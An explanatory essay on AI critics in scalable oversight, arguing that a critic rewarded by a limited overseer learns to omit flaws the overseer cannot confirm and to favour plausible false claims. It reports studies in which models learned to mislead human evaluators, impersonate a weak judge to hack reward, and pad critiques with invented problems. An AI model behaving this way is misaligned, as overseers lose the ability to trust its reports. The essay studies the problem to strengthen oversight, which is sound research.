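# Why an AI critic rewarded by a limited overseer inherits its blind spots

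## How an AI critic is trained and why overseers use one

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer, then writes down what is wrong with the answer. A person, or a weaker model that the developers trust more, reads the critique and then judges the answer. Critics are part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when their work is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to judge alone. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an early critic at OpenAI to find faults in summaries of short texts. By late 2025 the company was using critics daily because, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), coding systems produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same title,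 Trębacz (2025) reported that an automated reviewer checks every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside OpenAI, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. Those reactions suggest that developers found the comments useful, but they don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

### Reward for answers that look right

Developers need critics because of how they train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs with a high reward more likely. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Essays and computer programs usually have no score, so developers ask people to judge them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual method into three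 steps. First, people rate or compare a sample of outputs. Then a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Finally, the original model trains against those predictions, which are far cheaper to obtain than human ratings. In a common variant, another language model rates the outputs instead of people.

This procedure rewards outputs for looking good to the evaluator. That does no harm as long as the evaluator can tell good work from bad, but otherwise a wrong answer that looks right earns as much reward as a right one. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object. Its evaluators saw only flat images of the scene, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle.

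Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the same effect in text. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and paid people to judge outputs before and after training. Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the passage task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models picked out or invented supporting evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that still passed the tests evaluators thought of running. The size of the effect is specific to that set-up, because evaluators had only three minutes for a passage and ten for a program, and the researchers deliberately designed the reward for programs to imitate hurried testing.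 More time would presumably have helped the evaluators, up to a point.

Language models that act as evaluators have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the only judge. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

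### Why a critic should help

An AI critic is meant to help overseers catch work that looks right but isn't. This should help because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. Someone can read a long novel twice without noticing that the heroine's eyes are blue in chapter 3 and brown in chapter 30, but can check in a minute if given the two page numbers. Leike (2023) makes the same point about software in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Nobody finds every bug in a large codebase, but a programmer who is told which line fails, and on which input, can check whether the bug is real.

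Saunders and colleagues built test tasks in which this asymmetry is exact. One task uses a logical formula made of many clauses, each of which holds if at least one of its three terms is true. The answer is a list of true and false values that should make every clause hold. An overseer can verify a critique such as "this clause fails" by looking up three values, whereas verifying the answer requires going through the whole formula.

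The advantage is smaller when people evaluate ordinary prose. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw model-written critiques found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries. Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when shown eight model-written critiques. This help did not appreciably lower the quality of the evaluators' own critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones. The assisted group still missed more than half of the planted flaws, on a task that takes a person about ten minutes.

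A critic's objection is also useful only to someone who checks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added a critic to five pairings of a strong answer model with a weaker judge, on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairings, the judge endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, the judge tended to accept its objections without checking them, and adding the critic brought no improvement. The authors acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

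The observation also has exceptions. Leike concedes some from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. Saunders and colleagues give an example that is more worrying for everyday use. A critique of a plan to deal with climate change may rest on a claim about economics, and checking that claim may require forecasting the climate, which leaves the overseer with a question as hard as the original one.

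### One training round

Training with a critic involves three roles. The answer model does the work, and the critic points out flaws in it. The overseer, who may be a person, a model or a person with helpers, makes the judgement that sets the reward. One network can fill two of these roles. For example, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, with different instructions for each role.

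Each training round in Kenton and colleagues' experiment begins with a mathematics problem. The answer model reasons in private and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The overseer reads the problem, solution and critique and judges eight separate times whether the final answer is correct. The answer model receives a reward of *r*, the share of verdicts in favour of the answer, and the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favour the answer, the answer model gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The learning algorithm then makes well-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The overseer never changes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training.

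This arrangement sets the two models against each other, as in debate methods. In a more cooperative arrangement, the overseer judges the critique as well as the answer. Saunders and colleagues collected judgements of this kind. In one example, the question was about the setting of a story about a quiet king named Steve, and the answer was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game. A labeller marked the critique as helpful, and a revised answer then named Minecraft. This makes it an accepted critique, meaning one that the overseer judges valid, whether or not it is true.

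Many experiments run only half of the round, training the critic on answers from a fixed model. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) because of cost. They assumed that contractors who catch more bugs will produce better training data for the answer model, but noted that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent biases.

### Three ways to train a critic

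The simplest method trains the critic to imitate human critiques, without using a reward. Saunders and colleagues paid people to write critiques, then trained their model to make the human critique *c* more probable given the question *q* and the answer *a*. They remark that the resulting model was unlikely to produce a critique that no human labeller would have written, which is a serious limit if the critic is meant to notice what people overlook.

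Reinforcement learning removes that limit, because the overseer only has to recognise a good critique, not write one. The critic samples several critiques, and the overseer judges them. The overseer's verdict, *V*(*q*, *a*, *c*), is 1 if the overseer accepts the critique and 0 if not. Training pushes the critic towards critiques with the highest expected *V*.

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a critic for computer code, in this way. Contractors rated competing critiques of the same program from 1 to 7, a reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the critic was trained to score well with that model. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. Most of the training programs contained bugs that the contractors had inserted, partly because, the researchers explain, contractors can struggle to tell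 whether an obscure objection is right. Contractors could see at once whether a critique had caught a bug they had inserted, but their rating of the rest of the critique depended on what they could work out. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, and the researchers suspect that the ratings had become too inconsistent to learn from.

The same method is now spreading to tasks with no checkable answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic on a judge's opinion of whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the answer model uses it and whether the revision improves the point in question, so a weakness counts as real only if the judge thinks it is.

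Developers can also reward a critic using problems whose correct answers they know, as Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did in *Critique-RL*. In the first stage, the critic received a reward of 1 if it correctly judged whether an answer was right and 0 otherwise. The second stage added a reward when the answer model produced a correct revision after reading the critique. Rewards based on the revision alone had produced poor critics, which either discouraged the answer model from changing wrong answers or persuaded it to change right ones.

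Knowing the correct verdict on an answer does not settle which of the critic's stated flaws exist, so in practice the methods are combined. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the critic was rewarded for predicting the score. The reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the experts' score and *s*′ the critic's. Because a critic could earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the errors, the reward was multiplied by the verdict of a second model, trained on expert grades of critiques, which judges whether the stated errors are really in the proof. The average quality of the critiques, as measured by that same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. At this stage the target scores still came from experts, and the overseer model judged only the stated flaws. In the last two training iterations, models also supplied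 the scores for new proofs. The paper justifies this partly by the familiar hope that checking a stated issue is easier than finding one.

The argument about inherited blind spots concerns critics that are rewarded when the overseer accepts the flaws they state. Overseers need these critics most because, as Kenton and colleagues observe, developers who had the correct answers would train on those answers instead. If an answer has a real flaw that the overseer cannot confirm even after reading the critique, the critic may never learn to mention it.

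## Flaws an overseer misses and flaws it cannot check

"Blind spot" can mean a flaw that an overseer overlooks but would recognise at once if someone pointed to it, or one that it cannot confirm even after reading a clear description. Critics help a good deal with overlooked flaws. The argument that a critic inherits its overseer's blind spots holds only for flaws that the overseer cannot confirm.

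### Three critiques of one patch

Suppose an AI model writes a patch, a small change to existing code, for an online shop's payment service. The patch makes the service try again whenever the bank's server fails to answer. A critic could write any of three critiques.

Critique A correctly points out that a log message labels the waiting time as seconds when the number is in milliseconds. The error is minor, and the overseer can confirm it by reading two lines.

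In Critique B, the critic warns that on a very busy day the repeated requests will pile up faster than the bank can answer them, and the payment service will stop working. The warning is correct, and the problem is serious. The critic predicts the failure because the patch resembles many programs that failed the same way, but it cannot write a test that triggers the failure, and the shop's test system never carries enough traffic to show it.

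According to Critique C, the patch opens a new connection at every attempt and never closes it, so the service slowly runs out of memory. This common error is called a memory leak. The claim is false, because a library that the patch uses closes the connections automatically.

An overseer can accept A with confidence. B and C both sound like warnings from an experienced engineer, and an overseer with ordinary tools and a few minutes can hardly tell them apart.

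### Four classes of flaw

What a critic can do about a flaw depends on what the overseer can confirm and what the critic knows. A critic counts as knowing about a flaw if its internal computation registers the flaw, even if its critique doesn't mention it.

A missed flaw is one the overseer would not find alone but can confirm once a critic points it out. The wrong unit in critique A is a missed flaw if the overseer would have overlooked it.

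An uncheckable flaw is a real flaw that the overseer cannot confirm even after a critic has pointed it out. Critique B describes one. The critic can identify the flaw, describe it in plain language, and give partial evidence, such as the names of the functions involved, but the overseer still has to take the conclusion on trust.

An inexpressible flaw is one that the critic knows about but cannot state in concepts the overseer has. Saunders and colleagues compare this to recognising animals. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, but few can explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. They concede that research on critiques does not address flaws that a model cannot put into words, and that this may be a core difficulty of alignment. At most, the critic could warn that something is wrong somewhere, but the overseer would have nothing specific to check. Saunders and colleagues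 told the people who wrote their training critiques to avoid such broad complaints.

Finally, an unknown flaw is one the critic has not noticed either. No change to the reward can make a critic report what it does not know, although a reward may teach it to look harder. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, give a recent indication of how many flaws critics leave out. They collected bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, traced each to the change that introduced it, and asked AI reviewers to examine that change without telling them it contained a bug. On open-source projects, the best reviewer, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. The reviewers did worse when finding the bug required reasoning about distant parts of the program,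 and some failed because they trusted a misleading description of the change. On a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

Reviewers had noticed some of the flaws they were counted as missing in that benchmark. The researchers scored only the reviewers' top comments, so a reviewer that noticed a bug but ranked it sixth or left it out got the same score as one that never noticed it. Still, the rapid improvement suggests that better models will be able to find many of these flaws. The benchmark also contains only flaws that a human eventually confirmed.

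### What people overlook

People miss many flaws that they could easily confirm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to complete six short Python tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent delivered code with a silent defect, an error that passed the automatic checks the participants had to run. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

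How often participants caught the error varied widely between tasks. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of twelve participants noticed. Another task asked for code that merges overlapping class times. The agent's code also merged classes that ran back to back, and only one of twelve participants noticed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks. In 23 of those cases, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases but misread it in five of them. They also had little sense of what they had overlooked. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

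Nearly all of these defects look like missed flaws. Each can be described in one sentence and confirmed with a short test. For the billing code, the test is to enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the balance is zero. A critic that suggested this test would have given many participants what they lacked, but the study did not include a separate critic, so it does not measure how much one would have helped. In a comparison condition where the automatic checks failed and a comment explained why, participants readily saw that the code was faulty. However, those defects were much cruder, and in some the function returned nothing.

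### How much a critic recovers

The classic experiment on whether critics help people catch flaws they would otherwise miss is the 2022 study of summaries by Saunders and colleagues, which used models far weaker than today's. Labellers judged summaries with planted flaws, summaries written by the model, and summaries written by people summarising honestly. They wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could think of, with no time limit. They judged each kind of summary with and without the model's critiques, which made six conditions. For each question, six labellers took one condition each.

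The planted flaws provide the cleanest test. The researchers asked for summaries that were clearly wrong but would take a reader a long time to recognise as wrong, which is close to the definition of a missed flaw. The writer of each summary then checked whether the labellers' critiques had caught the flaw. Help from the model raised the detection rate from 27% to 45%, with each figure uncertain by about five percentage points. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Labellers could adopt a model-written critique by pressing a button, and they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The gain was largest for minor flaws and smaller for major and critical ones.

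These results are good evidence that a critic can direct an overseer to flaws the overseer would otherwise miss. They provide no evidence about flaws the overseer cannot check, because a human writer understood every planted flaw well enough to plant and describe it.

Current critics find far more of the flaws that human reviewers miss. Some of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark had escaped the original human review, and developers discovered them only after the code was merged. The best AI reviewer identified 64.2% of these bugs. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so this figure doesn't show how many of them a developer would also have to read.

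In principle, a critic could even report a flaw that no human knows about. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator is a model that judges whether an answer is flawed without explaining why. If developers trained one on human labels of safe and unsafe code, it would learn to classify the vulnerable code as safe, because people would have labeled it that way. A model trained to predict whether people would accept a critique might instead rate a description of the vulnerability highly, because an expert who read the description could verify it. A critic trained against that model might then report the vulnerability. Saunders and colleagues call this discussion highly speculative, and they note that there may also be vulnerabilities a model cannot explain. The critic would also have to write such a critique at least once during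 training for the reward to reinforce it.

The example shows why a critic does not inherit a blind spot merely because its overseer is unaware of a flaw. No overseer knows about the vulnerability before reading the critique, but the critic can still be rewarded for reporting it because the overseer gives its verdict afterwards.

A critic's comments can also draw an overseer's attention away from other flaws. In an experiment with 29 developers, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small programs and compared unaided reviews with reviews that started from GPT-4's comments. Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported. They found more minor problems than unaided reviewers did, but not a greater number of serious ones, and they tended to look mainly at the places GPT-4 had commented on. The experiment was small and the model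 is now old. If the pattern persists, a critic that reports the wrong unit in the payment patch but not a serious missed flaw elsewhere could leave the overseer less likely to find that flaw than it would be without a critic.

### Checkability is a matter of degree

Whether an overseer merely misses a flaw or cannot check it depends on the overseer's time, tools and expertise. Someone with ten minutes and a laptop cannot check Critique B. Given an afternoon, a copy of the payment service and a program that simulates a hundred thousand customers, the same person could watch the service fail. An engineer who has run payment systems for years might be able to check the critique without the copy or the simulation.

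One way to put a number on checkability is to ask how much more often the overseer accepts a critique of some kind when it is true than when it is false. With *V* = 1 again meaning that the overseer accepts the critique, the measure is

P(*V* = 1 | the critique is true) − P(*V* = 1 | the critique is false).

The result is 1 if the overseer's verdicts are always right. It is 0 if the overseer accepts true and false critiques equally often, so that its verdicts carry no information about which critiques are true.

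An experiment on a related task suggests that checkability can fall far below 1, even for short programs. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short Python functions with assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. One function returns the elements that two lists share, each listed once. A wrong assertion for it keeps duplicates from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejects the correct result, [1]. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, so they accepted about 51% of the incorrect ones. By the measure above, checkability was about 0.23.

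Like critique C, an assertion can be a plausible but false claim about code, although it is not a critique. The programmers rated their confidence at roughly 4 out of 5 for both kinds of judgement. Plain-English explanations did not improve their accuracy overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did. A fluent account of the imaginary memory leak might therefore make an overseer more confident in its verdict without making the verdict more accurate.

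Expertise seems to matter a great deal. Among Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The effect of time is less clear from their data. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but repairing a defect itself takes time. Tufano and colleagues provide clearer evidence that checking takes time. They gave some developers a list of every planted problem, presented as the work of an AI. These developers took as long as those who reviewed the code without help, because they had to interpret each comment and compare it with the code.

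A critic can reduce the overseer's work by doing some of the checking itself. If it ran the payment service under simulated traffic and attached the record of the failure, B would be nearly as easy to confirm as A. AI reviewers currently do little of this. The best one in Yang and colleagues' study ran code in 9.7% of its turns and spent most of the others reading and searching.

Many "uncheckable" flaws could be checked with more time or better tools. But during training, the critic's reward depends on the verdict the overseer gives with the time and tools it has in that round. If confirming a flaw takes a week and the overseer has ten minutes, the critic gets the same reward for reporting it as for reporting a flaw that nobody could ever confirm.

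Because this boundary moves, researchers can create uncheckable flaws on purpose. Saunders and colleagues suggest giving overseers too little time or hiring ones without the relevant expertise, and treating the verdicts of better-informed people as correct. Researchers can then see which real flaws the weaker overseer fails to confirm, and whether a critic trained on that overseer's judgements still reports them.

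## Why the reward gives a critic no reason to report uncheckable flaws

There is a simple argument that a critic trained on such an overseer's judgements will not learn to report the flaws the overseer cannot confirm. It has four premises:

1. The critic's reward depends only on what the overseer can observe.
2. The critic can predict which critiques the overseer will accept.
3. Training makes a critic more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.
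4. Some serious flaws are uncheckable.

If these premises hold, a true report of an uncheckable flaw earns the critic no more reward than an equally convincing false one. The critic may have information that shows which report is true, but the reward gives it no reason to use that information.

### Objections to the premises

Most critic training bases the reward only on what the overseer can observe. Some researchers even write the overseer's limits into their definitions. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a valid critique as one that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget, so a true critique that the verifier cannot confirm within that budget does not count as valid.

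The argument does not apply where developers know the truth independently, as with planted bugs, because they can then base the reward on the truth. But planted bugs are unlikely to resemble the flaws that nobody can confirm. A critic that learns to be honest about known flaws may not stay honest about others, but that is a separate question, which matters for alternative rewards.

Even early critics could predict to some extent what an overseer would accept, even though overseers disagree with one another and make careless mistakes. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained the same network to write critiques and to predict whether a labeller would call a given critique valid and helpful. They scored each critique by dividing the probability the network gave to "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In one experiment, the model wrote eight critiques of a summary, picked the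 one it predicted to be most helpful, and revised the summary accordingly. This worked modestly better than writing a single critique and revising in response to it, so the predictions carried some information.

The argument would also hold if the critic predicted nothing, because training strengthens accepted critiques whether or not the critic has an internal model of the overseer. Prediction matters mostly in new situations, where a critic that can predict acceptance can recognise, before it has had a series of critiques rejected, that an unfamiliar flaw will be hard for the overseer to confirm.

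A deeper objection comes from the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which denies that a trained model will come to value reward for its own sake. It argues that reward instead "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a model for picking up trash, for example, strengthens whatever routines helped it recognise trash, look for it and put it away. A critic rewarded for thousands of accurate reports might likewise acquire a general habit of reporting any flaw it believes exists. It would then warn about the payment service in Critique B, even though the overseer can't confirm the warning.

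A critic that learns to report checkable flaws honestly may carry the habit over to uncheckable ones, but there the reward does nothing to maintain it. If rejected critiques are penalised, each honest warning that the overseer rejects weakens the habit a little. This argument requires only that training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward and weakens behaviour that earns less. The critic doesn't have to want reward or discover every mistake in how the overseer gives it.

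Training can also quickly produce crude shortcuts. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to judge whether mathematical solutions were correct. On unbalanced training data, it soon drifted towards calling every solution false. Developers add some pressure too, because they tend to keep training methods that produce high reward and abandon the rest. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* makes this point, although a participant in the discussion doubted that the pressure is strong enough to produce models that care about reward. Experiments are needed to determine how much of an honest habit survives in practice.

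The last premise, that some serious flaws are uncheckable, may hold even if overseers have more time and better tools. Casper and colleagues regard the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time. They classify mistakes due to haste or missing information as tractable, meaning that better versions of the usual training method could address them.

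*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI systems that carry out safety research on their successors, where uncheckable flaws would matter a great deal. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far it applies. Experts may disagree about this judgement, and a report that gets it wrong may contain no false statement that a reviewer could point to. Later experiments usually expose such errors in physics, but in safety research the first clear evidence of a mistake may be the release of a dangerous system.

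This example makes it plausible that some uncheckable flaws are serious. It doesn't show how common such flaws are, and the argument's practical importance depends heavily on that.

### Equal evidence earns equal reward

Two versions of the payment patch illustrate the central step of the argument. The fragile version will fail under heavy traffic, as Critique B warns, and the sturdy version will not. The critic can tell them apart. The overseer can read both but doesn't understand why the difference matters, and both pass every test it has time to run. The critic could write the same warning about either version.

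Let *e* stand for the overseer's evidence, meaning everything that can affect its verdict: what it understands of the patch, the wording of the critique *c*, and the results of any tests. Let *r*(*e*) be the average reward the overseer gives when it has evidence *e*. Because the reward depends only on this evidence, the critic's expected reward for writing *c* when the flaw is real is

E[reward | *c*, real] = Σ P(*e* | *c*, real) × *r*(*e*).

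When the flaw is not real, it is

E[reward | *c*, not real] = Σ P(*e* | *c*, not real) × *r*(*e*).

Each sum runs over all the evidence *e* the overseer might have. If a flaw is completely uncheckable, each *e* is just as likely when the flaw is real as when it is not. The two sums then have identical terms, so the expected rewards are equal.

The critic therefore gains no reward by using its ability to tell fragile patches from sturdy ones. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and that, for either kind, the warning earns an average reward of *w* and silence earns *s*. A critic that warned only about fragile patches would average (*w* + *s*)/2. A critic that always chose the option with the higher average reward would earn the larger of *w* and *s*, which is at least as much. The same reasoning covers any other critique of these patches. If some wording led the overseer to a test that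 distinguished the two kinds, the flaw would be checkable.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online explanation of this problem, makes the same point with pictures of cats. Some of the pictures have a secret message hidden in the image data, and the overseer wants pictures without one. If it cannot tell which is which, it has to give every picture the same score. A comment on the page adds that a short proof can show that a picture is bad, but not that it is good. If a critic supplied such a proof by extracting the hidden message, the message would be a missed flaw, but Critique B comes with no such proof.

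*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem formally. In one of its examples, an assistant installs software while a person sees only a log of what it did. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used a command that suppresses error messages. The person's feedback therefore reveals only an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely the person thinks each outcome is, and more feedback of the same kind would not separate the two values.

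They also describe an exception in which the person knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly. The person's ratings would then be right on average, even without seeing any particular outcome. Similarly, a critic's overseer might know that, say, nine in ten of its traffic warnings are true, and accept more of them for that reason. The critic would then gain by raising the share of true warnings.

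Lang and colleagues call their exception unrealistic, and it seems just as unrealistic for critics. To learn the share of true warnings, the overseer would need to find out which were true. It could use the critic's record on checkable flaws as a guide, but a critic could be very accurate about those flaws and still be careless about everything else.

In practice, the overseer usually has at least a small chance of being able to check a flaw, and the reward then slightly favours the truth. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes building on such small chances. It assumes that developers can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose concealed information. Even if the overseer rarely receives the right hint, a large enough penalty could make the expected reward for concealment lower than for disclosure.

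The penalty can deter a model that learns from experience only if the model encounters it or understands it in advance. If the right hint turns up in one round in a thousand, a critic that conceals something in 100 rounds has only about a 10% chance of ever being penalized. The proposal assumes that the model correctly understands the modified reward, which would solve this problem. But the proposal cannot help where no hint would expose the flaw.

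### From indifference to silence

When true and false warnings get the same reward, the reward gives the critic no incentive to prefer true ones. The critic may still learn to give warnings, depending on how their reward compares with the reward for doing something else.

Suppose the overseer accepts one warning in ten and a rejected warning carries no penalty. If critiques can be as long as the critic likes, adding a warning such as Critique B slightly increases the critic's reward on average, so training would encourage such warnings. The critic would report the real danger to the payment service, but also every imaginary danger that sounded equally convincing. McAleese and colleagues observed a milder version of this problem. Longer critiques got better ratings for covering the bugs in a program, but they also contained more invented problems and trivial complaints.

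Developers therefore have a strong motive to penalise rejected critiques. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) considers several critics that may each flag an answer or abstain. If enough of them flag it, an outside procedure settles the matter. The paper recommends rewarding critiques that contribute to a correct verdict and penalising false alarms and unnecessary escalation. This is sensible as long as the outside procedure can identify a true critique. If it can't, a true critique counts as a false alarm, and the critic learns to abstain.

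Limited space can also lead a critic to leave out uncheckable flaws, even without a penalty. Kenton and colleagues capped the length of their critiques, and a human reviewer will not read a very long list either. If there is room for only one point, the critic will choose a remark that the overseer accepts nine times in ten over a warning it accepts once in ten. Common training algorithms have a similar effect, because they compare each critique's reward with the average for other attempts at the same task. If the average is 0.5, a critique that gets a reward of 0.1 becomes less likely, even though that reward is positive.

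The critic may also never try such warnings during training, so the reward has nothing to strengthen. Before the model in *Critique to Verify* was trained on critiques, it wrote almost no critiques that met the requirements. It sometimes repeated its instructions or copied the solution it was supposed to assess, so the researchers first had to train it on example critiques. Examples written by people will mostly describe flaws that people can see. If a critic writes a warning like Critique B once in 10,000 attempts, and the overseer accepts one such warning in ten, the critic would be rewarded for it about once in 100,000 attempts.

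A model is even more likely to stay silent about flaws if it both does the work and explains it, and is rewarded more when the work looks good. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers rewarding a model for informative explanations as well as for good work. He notes that when an honest explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of an action, the model will tend either to choose actions that are easy to explain or to choose ones that look good and withhold the explanation. Developers can avoid this conflict by giving the critic a separate reward that does not rise when the answer succeeds. They would still have to deal with penalties, limited space and warnings the critic never tries.

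The critic might also be able to say honestly that the overseer cannot check the answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* allows critics to claim "obscurity", meaning that an answer omits or fails to explain steps the verifier would need to check it within budget. An overseer can often confirm such a claim. These claims could help by pushing the answer model towards work that is easier to check. But the claim applies equally well to the fragile patch and the sturdy patch, so the overseer still can't use it to tell which one will fail.

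### What each critique earns

A small calculation shows how these incentives apply to the three critiques of the payment patch. Suppose that an accepted critique earns 1, a rejected critique costs 0.5, and silence earns 0. If the overseer accepts a critique with probability *p*, its expected reward is

*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than one third. The formula has no term for whether the critique is true or how serious the flaw is.

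Suppose the overseer accepts A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.5. These probabilities are invented, although the one for C is close to what Kaufman and colleagues measured for false claims about short programs. The last column of the table shows what happens if developers try to encourage important warnings by raising the reward from 1 to 5 for an accepted claim that the critic labels "serious".

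| Critique | True? | Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | With 5 for accepted "serious" claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong unit in a log message | Yes | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 (not labelled serious) |
| B: failure under heavy traffic | Yes | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.05 |
| C: memory leak | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Under the original rewards, the critic does best by reporting the trivial error and the imaginary one, and leaving out the warning that matters most. The bonus for serious claims makes Critique B barely worth writing, but it gives the false claim of a memory leak a far higher expected reward than anything else on the list. It also lowers the acceptance rate at which a claim becomes worth making from one in three to one in eleven, so many other false alarms become worthwhile too.

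Changing the reward for an accepted critique or the penalty for a rejected one does not fix this, because the critic's expected reward still rises with the chance of acceptance. Since the overseer is more likely to accept C than B, any penalty large enough to discourage C will also discourage B, and any bonus large enough to encourage B will encourage C even more. The developers would have to reward true claims more than false ones, which would require them to know which claims are true.

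The same reward can discourage a critic from reporting serious flaws that the overseer is able to check. McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of a faulty program. One correctly identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other raises two minor quibbles and makes no errors. They consider the first arguably more useful. Suppose the overseer accepts the serious bug and each quibble with probability 0.9, and always rejects the false claim. The expected reward is then 0.35 for the first critique and 1.7 for the second. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate several qualities of a critique separately, so their own reward was not this crude.

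The rewards also suggest how quickly training might weaken a habit of honest reporting. Over 20 rounds with one flaw each, if 19 flaws resemble A and one resembles B, an honest critic that reports every flaw it knows about earns 15.80 in total. A selective critic that keeps quiet about the uncheckable flaw earns 16.15, about 2% more. That incentive is weak, and the honest habit might well withstand it, especially if the model finds it hard to learn when to stay silent. If ten of the 20 flaws resemble B, the honest critic earns 5.0 and the selective critic 8.5. On these figures, the pressure to stay silent grows as the work becomes harder to check, which is when overseers rely on critics most.

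### What happens to the answers

A critic that leaves out uncheckable flaws can still improve the answers people end up using. Suppose an answer model produces 100 answers, of which 30 have a checkable flaw, 10 have an uncheckable flaw, and 60 are sound. With the critic's help, the overseer finds and discards 27 of the 30 with checkable flaws.

| | Before the critic | After the critic |
|---|---|---|
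| Sound answers | 60 | 60 |
| Answers with a checkable flaw | 30 | 3 |
| Answers with an uncheckable flaw | 10 | 10 |
| Share of all answers that are flawed | 40% | about 18% |
| Share of flawed answers whose flaw is uncheckable | 25% | 77% |

This is a real improvement, and no new flaws have appeared. If the answer model repaired the 27 answers instead of losing them, the flawed share would fall further, to 13%. The size of the benefit depends on how much harm each kind of flaw causes. If an uncheckable flaw causes ten times as much harm as a checkable one, the critic removes two thirds of the flawed answers but only about a fifth of the total harm.

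The critic also makes the overseer's estimate of quality less reliable. Suppose the overseer inspects every answer and finds every flaw it can confirm. Before the critic's work, it would conclude that 30% of the answers were flawed, when the true figure was 40%. Afterwards, it would find three flaws in 73 answers and conclude that 4% were flawed, when the true figure was 18%. Quality would have improved, but by much less than the overseer believed.

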